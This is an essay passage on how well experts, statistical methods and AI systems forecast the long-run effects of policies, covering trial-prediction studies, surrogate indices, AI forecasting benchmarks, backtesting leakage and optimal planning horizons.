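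Randomised trials avoid both problems. Researchers choose at random who gets a programme, and the people left out show roughly what would have happened without it. The accuracy of predictions about trial results is therefore the best evidence on whether anyone can foresee a policy's effects.

### How well do people predict trial results?

In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes under 18 different arrangements of pay and encouragement. They asked 208 experts to predict how hard people would work under 15 of these arrangements. *Predicting Experimental Results* reports that the average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Many experts wrongly expected very low pay to put people off working.

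Experts made smaller errors than non-experts but were no better at ranking the arrangements. Ranking matters because planners often have to choose between programmes, which they can do without knowing exactly how well each one works. Experts with more citations, higher academic rank or experience with this kind of experiment were no more accurate than other experts.

Experts' forecasts were much worse in a large study of gym attendance. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) tested 54 four-week digital programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes raised weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful programme gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

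Some of that failure may not be the judges' fault. The 54 programmes averaged at most about 1,100 members each, so luck probably affected the final order. The programmes that worked also had fairly similar effects, which are harder to rank in advance than the effects of paying people and not paying them. But only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended, so even a judge who had picked the winners would have learned little about lasting change.

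*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers 53,298 forecasts on 100 research projects, 66 of which have results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the particular field didn't help. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

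Individual experts are a poor guide to which of two policies will work better. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis asked 863 academics to forecast the results of seven large trials, on subjects such as psychotherapy and vaccination. Only 65% of individual forecasts identified the better of two policies, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, people predicted benefits from a programme that turned out to have none, and self-declared experts were especially unwilling to change their minds when told it was ineffective.

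Most of these forecasts concern effects within weeks or months. Bernard and colleagues tested longer lead times by asking 511 people to predict the short-run and long-run effects of seven trials, each with results at least five years after the programme began. Experienced forecasters did better than academics, partly because they were better calibrated, and both groups did better than members of the public. But neither group consistently beat simple rules. Giving people extra details about the programme or its setting didn't measurably improve their predictions.

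The study's 25,980 forecasts all concern the same seven trials, so one surprising trial could have made thousands of them wrong at once. This makes the study weak evidence about long-run effects in general, though it gives no reason to think that people foresee them well.

### Estimating the end from the beginning

A planner who can run a trial but can't wait for its final results has another option. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, estimate a long-run effect from several short-run ones. They need a second set of data, on other people whose short-run and long-run outcomes are both known. From those people they calculate:

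surrogate index = expected long-run outcome, given short-run outcomes and starting characteristics

They then work out the index for everyone in the trial:

long-run effect = average index with the programme − average index without it

Suppose smaller classes raise pupils' maths scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. If older records show that adults earn $100 a year more for each extra point in maths and $150 more for each extra point in reading, the estimated effect on earnings is 4 × $100 + 2 × $150 = $700 a year.

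The method works only if the programme affects the long-run outcome entirely through the short-run outcomes in the index. If smaller classes also make children more confident, and confidence raises earnings without raising test scores, the estimate will be too low. The link between short-run and long-run outcomes must also be the same in both sets of data. If employers have stopped caring about maths since the older records were made, the estimate will be too high.

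*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) explains that hidden causes can also distort a forecast. Motivated people may find jobs sooner and also keep them longer. Ordinary records would then overstate how much an early job leads to years of employment, because part of the reason is motivation. As a result, the index would overestimate the benefit of a programme that puts unmotivated people into early jobs.

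Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training trial from the 1980s, which followed welfare recipients for nine years. They hid the later results for the 5,445 people in Riverside and built the surrogate index from 13,725 people in three other parts of California. In Riverside, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The table compares that figure with the average effect up to a given date and with the surrogate index estimate at that date.

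| Data available | Average effect so far | Surrogate index | Actual nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

Anyone who assumed that the effect of the first 18 months would continue would have expected almost twice the true benefit. Technology companies often make estimates of this kind, using the short-run effect, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, in place of the long-run one. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls these estimates "autosurrogates". The surrogate index did better because it used data from the other locations on how well early employment usually predicts later employment.

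The nine-year average includes the 18 months that the researchers had already seen, so it makes the forecast look slightly better than it is. Inflation forecasts had a similar advantage in the Bundesbank's comparison. The forecast is still very good without those months. For the remaining seven and a half years, the index implies an effect of about 5.0 points, and the actual effect was about 5.3.

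But a researcher in the 1980s wouldn't have known to wait 18 months. After nine months the index was a third too low, and Athey and colleagues could see this only because they had the full results. They propose a library of past trials showing how much early data each kind of programme needs. Such a library would help with another job-training scheme, but not with a policy nobody has tried before.

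The method has also worked over a shorter period in a commercial setting. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used it to estimate effects on revenue over 18 months. From the second month onwards, the method's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue.

In a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Bernard checked the index against eight trials in poorer countries. The trials lasted 5 to 20 years and tested programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. On average, the index underestimated the benefits by 0.047 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's outcomes vary.

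Bernard then measured how the error grew with lead time. Long-range questions might be easier than short-range ones, so he compared forecasts of the same result made from different amounts of data. For example, a forecast of deworming's effect on income after ten years has a lead time of eight years if it uses two years of data, and four years if it uses six. The squared error grew by 0.0009 for each additional year of lead time, with a 95% range from −0.0013 to 0.0031.

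That range is too wide to show how far ahead the index is useful. The true effects had a variance of 0.054, which is the squared error of a baseline that predicts the average effect every time. At Bernard's central estimate, the index's squared error after 20 years would be 0.018, two thirds less than the baseline's. At the top of the range, the error would be 0.062, which is worse than the baseline. Bernard also corrected the forecasts for their tendency to be too low, which he could do only because he knew the results.

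### Moving to Opportunity

Moving to Opportunity, an American housing trial, shows what can go wrong when the important outcome hasn't happened yet. Between 1994 and 1998, it held lotteries for about 4,600 poor families living in public housing in five cities. Some won a rent voucher that they could use only in a neighbourhood with little poverty. Four to seven years later, researchers found that adults in those families earned no more than adults in families that had won nothing, and their children scored no better on tests than the other families' children. An evaluation 10 to 15 years after the lotteries also found no gain in adults' earnings.

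In 2016 the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz published results from the children's tax records. Children who had moved with one of these vouchers before age 13 were earning $3,477 (31%) more a year in their mid-twenties than similar children whose families had not won a voucher. Those who moved as teenagers earned no more and may have earned slightly less.

Splitting participants by age after a disappointing result can produce a positive result by chance. The split is more credible here because a separate study of millions of American families also found that children gained more from moving to a better area the younger they were when they moved.

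The early researchers were right about the adults. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that the vouchers had no effect on anyone's earnings, because the youngest children were years away from their first jobs. A surrogate index based on test scores would have wrongly forecast an effect near zero, because the scores hadn't changed. Better short-run measures might have revealed the benefit to these children, but nobody knew in 2002 which ones to use.

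### What AI adds

In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer as representative Americans would in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the results, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 roughly matched the combined forecast of 119 experts on one large study. The correlation with the results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

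A high correlation means a forecaster got the pattern of effects right, but every prediction could still be twice the true size. Survey experiments also usually measure what people say minutes after reading something. Researchers soon moved on to forecasting experiments in ordinary life. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reached about 78% accuracy on 276 such experiments in economics, according to *The AI interviewer*.

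Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested how well newer models predict the size of effects. The models were given researchers' published plans and predicted the results without internet access. To keep the answers out of the training data, Vivalt tested each model only on papers whose results appeared after its training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 questions from 21 papers.

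Half of Astra's forecasts missed by less than about 0.053 standard deviations, which is less than one point on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Its average squared error was 0.0213, which is 47% lower than the 0.0400 from always predicting no effect and 39% lower than the 0.0348 from predicting the average effect in the other papers. Some of Astra's measured error came from the trials themselves, which measure effects imprecisely. Where Vivalt could subtract that noise, Astra's error was 55% lower than the error from predicting the average effect.

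The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Except for the oldest, GPT-5.1, their 80% ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, and they gave wider ranges to the effects they predicted less well. By contrast, in DellaVigna and Vivalt's study, the more confident people were less accurate.

Neither simple rule uses any information about the programme, so beating them is easier than beating a good expert. Vivalt could also use only 1,459 of the original 14,103 questions across all the models, mostly because the rest had no clear match in the published results. Well-described trials may be easier to predict than the policies a government is unsure about. The averages combine effects measured at different times, so they can't show whether an AI that predicts a programme's effect after six months can also predict it after 20 years.

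Conditional forecasts about whole countries are harder to test. AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, and several companies sell conditional forecasts. But Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, and they wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. They expect AI to improve gradually, and they expect better measurements within a few months.

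AI may be better at separating cause from coincidence because it can make far more forecasts than people can. In the election example, a forecaster could predict the economy separately with and without a coming recession. Within each case, the chance of a bad economy is the same whoever wins, so the election's apparent effect on the economy disappears. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which an AI system could work through but a human team could not.

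The method still depends on choosing the right factors. If nobody thinks of the coming recession, the false effect remains. If someone includes a factor that the election changes, such as next year's tax rates, the comparison can hide part of a real effect. At least one company does something like this, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

The institute is trying to measure this with *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build civilisations over thousands of simulated years. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's effect and score an AI's forecast of it. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and in the real world. That is uncertain, because *Freeciv* has fixed rules and a limited set of possible events. An AI could learn every way a library affects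 a city in the game, whereas the people who studied Moving to Opportunity didn't know which early signs to look for.

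## Do AI forecasters see further ahead than people?

AI systems also forecast elections, wars and interest rates. In 2024 and 2025 they were well behind the best human forecasters, but by late 2026 they had roughly caught up. Nearly all of the scored questions had answers within a few months, so these results don't show whether AI systems can see further ahead than people.

### Level with the best people

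*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) became the most widely used academic test of AI forecasting. It has 1,000 questions about events that haven't happened yet, and the organisers regularly replace them. Some ask whether a published figure, such as a share price, will be higher on a later date. Others come from forecasting websites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Superforecasters and members of the public answered a sample of the questions in 2024.

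The scores use an index based on the Brier score:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

In October 2026, Harford reported that the best AI systems scored 68.8 and the typical superforecaster 68.9, on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special preparation scored a little over 61. The equivalent Brier scores are about 0.10 for both superforecasters and the best AI systems, and 0.14 for ordinary people.

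According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, scored worse than the superforecasters, but an equally accurate system would score at least that much worse 41% of the time by chance. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is about 15%, so they may well still be slightly less accurate.

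The Forecasting Research Institute had forecast fairly well when models would match superforecasters. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolated that trend and projected parity for late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

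The comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters' answers date from 2024 and the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do best in teams. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the institute itself accepts that its estimate gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

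The forecasting website Metaculus compares people and AI by having ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
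| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, people took the top four places in the summer, down from the top nine in the spring.

AI took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) treats recent tournament successes as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI's main advantage is speed. In half an hour it can do research that would take a skilled person a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

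### How the systems work

Most of these systems are ordinary language models inside a program that makes them research a question before answering it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model work on the same question separately, each searching the news and using what it finds to decide what to look up next. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a similar system. After every search, the model rewrites a note of its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open.

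The models also need a starting point, usually how often similar events happen or what will happen if nothing changes. Metaculus gives all its own bots the same instructions. Each bot must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. Metaculus also tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

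Forecasts from the same model often differ from run to run. In one of Murphy's examples, five runs on a single question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Averaging removes much of this noise. Alur and colleagues found that having another model read all the forecasts and produce a final one was less accurate than a plain average, because that model gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results than the average with a supervisor model that looks for points of disagreement and runs new searches to resolve them. In Murphy's early tests of this method, however, the plain average was more accurate.

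Averaging forecasts helps only when the forecasters are good. When Wilson combined the forecasts of all 274 bots in the summer contest instead of the best ten, their score against the professionals fell to −12.1.

The last step is a statistical correction. Language models tend to hedge, for example by giving 60% to an event whose true chance is 85%. A common remedy stretches the forecasts away from 50%:

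new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

With a = 2 and b = 0, the correction squares the odds, so 70% (odds of 7 to 3) becomes 84% (49 to 9) and 20% becomes 6%. Researchers choose a and b using past questions. Murphy found that the correction did not clearly improve a newer model's forecasts, perhaps because they were less hedged.

### Foresight or the market price?

Many systems are also given the current market price and can score well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. A forecast that only repeats the price has no skill if the price is the baseline.

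In a forum post, Dominus (2026) applied that baseline to ForecastBench. Of the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested by August, 442 had done worse than the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

AI did slightly better in other tests. Murphy's system beat a baseline of market prices and past frequencies overall. Its lead was clear on questions about published figures, but could have been luck on market questions. Bridgewater's system was less accurate than market prices on 1,610 questions from busy markets. Combining its forecasts with the prices still worked better than using the prices alone, so the system must have picked up information that the bettors had missed.

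### How far ahead do the tests reach?

ForecastBench has questions about published figures at up to eight lead times, from a week to ten years. But nobody can score the three-year forecasts made in 2024 until 2027, or the ten-year ones until 2034. The Cassi entry central to the argument about parity is dated 10 May 2026. If Cassi submitted it that day, July's announcement was based only on outcomes from about the first ten weeks after submission.

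The other tests also cover short periods. Murphy scored questions about published figures at 7, 30 and 90 days, an average of about six weeks. In spring 2026 Metaculus asked questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and all of them had answers by the end of May.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' forecasts with market prices on 1,367 events. As an event approached, market prices reflected new information faster than the models' forecasts did. AI may therefore do better relative to markets when an event is further away, but the study doesn't show how well AI would forecast years ahead.

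Better research may not add much reach either, because where errors grow by doubling, halving the initial error gains only one doubling time.

AI companies sell forecasts with long lead times. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one system for the chance that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. It gave 7%, a rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement suggests that the systems reason much as a good forecaster does, but it isn't evidence that any of them can forecast accurately as far ahead as 2040. All three probably drew on much the same history of failed cold vaccines, so they could easily all be wrong.

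### When growth stops

More capable models can be worse forecasters at longer lead times. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had 28 models forecast quantities such as treasury and population in the computer game *Freeciv*. At the shortest lead time, models with higher scores on general tests of ability made better forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.67. At the longest, the correlation was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to do worse.

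More capable models usually forecast better, but they do worse on series that grow faster and faster and then suddenly fall. Given the early stages of a simulated epidemic, they detected the exponential growth and extended it too far, so their forecasts were much too high once cases fell. When growth was linear before an equally sudden fall, the more capable models were still more accurate.

Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in American house prices three years ahead and in hyperinflations one to four years ahead. They chose those episodes because growth stopped, which makes extending a trend look worse than it usually is. But they also used every suitable measles season in American states from 1928 to 1962, whether severe or mild, and the correlation still fell from 0.64 at two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks.

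Telling the models what the numbers measured improved their forecasts of some series but not of hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6's response on Brazilian prices in the late 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its central forecasts followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions can hide large forecasting errors. Suppose a disease has 1,000 cases a week. One model forecasts 2,000 a week in six months, another forecasts 200,000, and the actual number is 1,500. If the question is whether weekly cases will be above 1,000, both models might give a probability of 95% and get the same excellent Brier score. ForecastBench has used only yes-or-no questions, though the institute that runs it planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

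The study compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether people or simple rules would have done better. It does show that a model's high score on short-term questions is a poor reason to trust its long-range forecast of something growing fast.

### Testing long lead times without waiting

A 20-year forecast made in 2026 can't be scored until 2046. Researchers can get results sooner by backtesting, or asking a model to forecast from a past date an outcome that is already known. If the model's training text ends in January 2025, it doesn't include later outcomes, but a backtest run in December 2026 can then cover less than two years. A longer backtest would have to start from an earlier date, and the model would have to disregard all the training text written after it.

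Telling a model to ignore what it knows about events after the forecast date doesn't work reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that this knowledge still affects the answers, especially when its connection to the question is indirect. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) finds that web searches also leak later information. Murphy used four layers of protection and still found later information in 1.5% of the search results.

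A partial leak can do a lot of damage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a contaminated forecast as a mixture:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Suppose a forecaster who didn't know the outcome would have given 40% to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If leaked knowledge of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 100%, the forecast becomes 70% and the error falls to 0.09. Moving it only 30% of the way still removes about half the error. The reduction is largest for outcomes that surprised people at the time, and a test of long-range foresight depends heavily on those.

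Zhang and Stadie show that the usual check for leaks, seeing whether a model does better on events from before its training data end, is uninformative. They scored five leading models only on events that came after their training data, so no outcome could have leaked. Four still did better on the earlier of these events, probably because models know more about the period close to the end of their data. A sounder check compares the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes. *TEMPO* (2026) tries to prevent leaks by training a model to use only evidence from before a given date.

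### Models that have read only old text

A cleaner solution is to train a model from scratch on text written before a past date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces such models for Polish, lists several others. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, built to keep hindsight out of forecasts, and Ranke-4B has versions whose training text ends between 1913 and 1946. Talkie, one of the largest, was trained on English text published before 1930.

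Researchers could use a model trained only on text written before 1913 to forecast events in 1937, which would match the 25-year lead time in Tetlock's study. No one seems to have published a score for such a test yet. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of its model on 2,344 historical events, but that test measured the model's knowledge and whether that knowledge stopped at its cutoff date.

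A real forecasting test of models trained only on historical text would be hard to interpret. Old text is scarce, so these models are much weaker than current ones, and a failure to foresee the 1930s might show only that the model was weak. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text were the best at judging which answers were likely for the period, but commercial models wrote better answers.

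The people who run the test can also introduce hindsight. Someone writing questions in 2026 knows which subjects turned out to matter, and asking a 1912 model whether one bomb will destroy a city by 1950 gives it a large hint. Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI software to read scanned pages because it can insert present-day facts into old documents. A thousand questions about 1912 to 1937 would also amount to far fewer independent tests, because so many events in that period depended on the First World War.

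### Simulated populations

Researchers can have a model answer questions as different members of a population would, then count the answers, instead of asking it for a forecast directly. GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments well this way, but those experiments span only a few minutes, and a forecast of attitudes in 2040 has to account for more than a decade of events.

A perfect simulation of American adults in 1996 would have shown only the level of support for same-sex marriage that Gallup had already measured. Support doubled by 2014, and the simulation could have forecast that only by predicting how people would change their minds.

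Researchers might be able to test this with models trained on old text. They could simulate the public of an earlier decade, expose it to later news and compare its opinions with real polls. But none of the models that Underwood and colleagues tested could yet represent the past fully convincingly. A simulation would also have to be more accurate than both a forecast of no change and a forecast that extends the existing trend, and no published simulation seems to have done so years ahead.

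### A prediction about the limit

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. The prediction still holds in December 2026, but AI is much closer to proving it wrong than when they made it. The Metaculus bots were 20 points behind the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and are now level. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but a year later thought the models were close.

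The results so far can't settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because both ForecastBench and Metaculus mix politics with subjects such as company results and sport, and "meaningfully" has no agreed threshold. AI would tie with the best people if they were already near the limit of what anyone can know about politics a few months ahead, but it would also tie with them at some point if it were overtaking them. If AI keeps improving at other tasks and stays level with people on politics, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right.

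A more direct test is under way. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes political forecasts from three AI companies beside those of the Metaculus community and, for six events, experts. Readers can sort the questions by lead time, so the results should eventually show whether AI's accuracy falls faster or more slowly than people's as lead time grows.

### Could AI make society harder to forecast?

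AI forecasters are improving, but AI may also be making their job harder. Nardo argues that people who forecast AI well did so when its future depended mostly on technical progress, and that it will now depend more on politics, the economy and culture, all of which AI will disrupt. For example, Nardo asks whether job losses will set off a populist backlash, and against whom.

Nardo concludes from two scenarios that the future has become harder to predict. In 2021 Kokotajlo, working alone, described a single course of events reaching five years ahead. *AI 2027* had a team, months of modelling and a lead time of only two years, yet it gives wide ranges and more than one possible course. But the later scenario may be vaguer only because the team was more careful. Showing that predictability has fallen would require comparing forecasters' skill on similar questions, at the same lead time, over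 several years.

There is better evidence that AI progress itself is hard to forecast, even for AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so in September. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think this shows a general problem. Still, anyone forecasting employment or elections in 2030 has to guess how capable AI will be by then, and any error in that guess will carry over into the forecast. Telling forecasters to expect faster growth isn't enough, because the models in Merrill and colleagues' study overestimated growth.

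Alur and colleagues note that if many traders in financial markets use AI forecasters, the remaining questions become harder to forecast, because prices will already reflect whatever the systems can predict.

These effects will be stronger in some areas than in others. Forecasts of how many 60-year-olds a country will have in 2046 are fairly safe. Party politics is more exposed, because chance events early on can decide which side a party takes on a new issue. Nardo's open questions include how Democrats will come to view the risk that AI destroys humanity.

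## How far ahead is it worth planning when forecasts decay?

A planning horizon is how far ahead an agent counts consequences when choosing what to do. The best planning horizon can be longer or shorter than the forecast horizon, the point at which forecasts stop beating a simple baseline.

A city can sensibly build a flood wall to last 80 years, although nobody can forecast which years will bring floods. If floods remain about as frequent as they were in the past, that frequency is enough to work out whether the wall is worth its cost.

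In other cases, an agent can stop planning well short of the forecast horizon. Suppose electricity will be so expensive tomorrow evening that a battery's owner will certainly sell everything stored in it. Then next week's prices can't affect whether to charge the battery tonight, however well the owner can forecast them. *How long is long enough?* (2024), a study of energy storage, defines a plan as long enough if no prices after it ends could change the best decision now. The paper calls the length of such a plan the "forecast horizon", a different sense from the one used here. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) similarly identifies the point beyond which more information about the future adds no profit.

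If the information is accurate, looking beyond that point only wastes effort. If it is inaccurate, looking further ahead can make the plan worse.

### Why a shorter plan can work better

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that moves between the states of a simple world and collects a reward at each step. The agent estimates from data how its actions change the world, then does whatever would be best if those estimates were right. Its rewards count over a fixed period, called the evaluation horizon, but it can choose a shorter planning horizon.

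Both horizons come from a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ^t times as much as an immediate one, which gives a horizon of roughly 1 ÷ (1 − γ) steps. A factor of 0.9 gives 10 steps, and 0.99 gives 100.

Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the agent can lose compared with the best possible policy. If *E* is the evaluation horizon, *H* is the planning horizon and the largest possible reward per step is 1, their result becomes

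loss ≤ (E − H) + 2H² × ε

with high probability. The first part is the cost of ignoring rewards beyond the planning horizon, and it shrinks as the agent looks further ahead. The second part comes from errors in the agent's model, and it grows with the square of the planning horizon. The model error ε falls as the agent gets more data, and four times as much data roughly halves it. The table shows the limit on the loss for an evaluation horizon of 100 steps.

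| Model error ε | Plan 10 steps | Plan 20 steps | Plan 40 steps | Plan 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | **95** | 100 | 140 | 500 |
| 0.0125 | 92.5 | **90** | 100 | 250 |
| 0.00625 | 91.3 | 85 | **80** | 125 |

In the table, the best planning horizon doubles each time the model error halves. The real relationship is slightly less regular, because the table holds ε fixed along each row, whereas it rises a little with the planning horizon. If the agent knows the rewards and cares only about the next one, the best policy doesn't depend on how it thinks the world will change. As it looks further ahead, more policies could be best under some beliefs about the world, until almost any policy could be. The agent is then more likely to overfit, which means choosing a policy that looks good only because of mistakes in its model.

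The formula explains why a best planning horizon exists, but it is too loose to use for calculating that horizon. The agent can't lose more than 100 in total, so a guarantee that it will lose at most 95 barely narrows the range of possible losses.

Jiang and colleagues also ran experiments on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and two actions. The evaluation horizon was about 100 steps, but with the small datasets they used, the best planning horizon averaged two or three. It lengthened as they added data. The effects of a mistake soon disappear in these problems because each action leads to one of five random states. Short plans would do worse where one choice affects everything that follows. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of the rewards, and of how the world changes, that limit the loss from planning only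 a short way ahead with an accurate model.

An agent can choose its horizon by holding back some data and checking which horizon would have done best on that data. In the experiments, this method came close to the best fixed horizon for each amount of data. Governments have far fewer comparable cases to hold back.

Later work on robot-like control tasks found the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how many steps ahead a planner looked while leaving its learned model unchanged. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, results on three tasks were 9% to 86% worse than at the standard setting of 6, because prediction errors compounded.

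That planner observes the real situation after every step and plans again, so it never has to follow a long plan to the end. A central bank can set interest rates in a similar way, but a government has to commit to a whole dam before it starts building.

The best planning horizon also depends on the subject. A finance ministry could reasonably estimate the number of pensioners 40 years ahead while assuming almost nothing about which party will be in power after the next election.

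### When to wait and when to commit

Suppose a city is considering a tram line because a forecast says that a district will grow. If the forecast is right, the line is worth 100. If it is wrong, the city loses 60. The city could first run a temporary bus service for a few years, at a cost of 10. The bus service would reveal whether the forecast is right, and the city could then build the line or drop it. If *p* is the chance that the forecast is right, the expected values are

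build now = 100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60

trial first = 100p − 10

At *p* = 0.5, building now is worth 20 and the trial is worth 40. Building now is better only if *p* is above 0.83, and if *p* is below 0.1 the city should do neither.

The decision therefore depends on how well calibrated the planners are. If they are 90% sure of the forecast, building now seems slightly better than the trial, at 84 against 80. But events that Tetlock's experts were 90% sure of happened only about 70% of the time. At 70%, the trial is better, at 60 against 52.

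The advantage of waiting disappears if waiting is expensive. The next table varies the cost of the trial, including any cost of the delay.

| Cost of trial and delay | Do nothing if *p* is | Run the trial if *p* is | Build now if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 10% | 10–83% | above 83% |
| 20 | below 20% | 20–67% | above 67% |
| 30 | below 30% | 30–50% | above 50% |
| 40 | below 37.5% | never | above 37.5% |

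A trial that costs more than 37.5 is never the best choice, even though it would show whether the line would succeed. Delay can also reduce the benefit. If land prices rise while the buses are running, so that a successful line is worth only 60 when the city builds it, building now is better than waiting whenever *p* is above 50%. A city that is 70% sure of success would then lose 20 by waiting, because building now is worth 52 and the trial is worth 32.

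Trials of long-run effects are rarely as informative as this one. The early results of Moving to Opportunity did not indicate that the youngest children would later earn more. If the bus service is a correct guide only 80% of the time, the value of *p* above which the city should build now falls from 83% to 56%.

Waiting is also pointless if a mistake costs little to undo. If the city could sell the tracks and lose only 10, building now would be worth at least as much as the trial, whatever the probability.

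Sometimes waiting does little harm and new information arrives anyway. The Forecasting Collaborative's teams, for example, did better once they had six more months of data. But by 2010 South Korea could already forecast the elderly share of its 2022 population almost perfectly, so waiting for a better forecast would only have left less time to prepare.

### Are we clueless about the far future?

A tram line's effects continue long after the city has finished evaluating it, and so do the effects of much smaller actions. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when other people get home. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of even a few seconds changes which child they have. Everything that child and their descendants do is then partly a consequence of the help.

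These effects persist, and they probably don't cancel out. Suppose an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Their total will typically be about 100 away from zero, which could easily outweigh the benefit of helping someone across a road. So nobody can know which of two actions will have the better consequences.

Greaves argues that people can still choose well. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value, so a person can decide by the effects they can foresee. Greaves calls this situation *simple* cluelessness.

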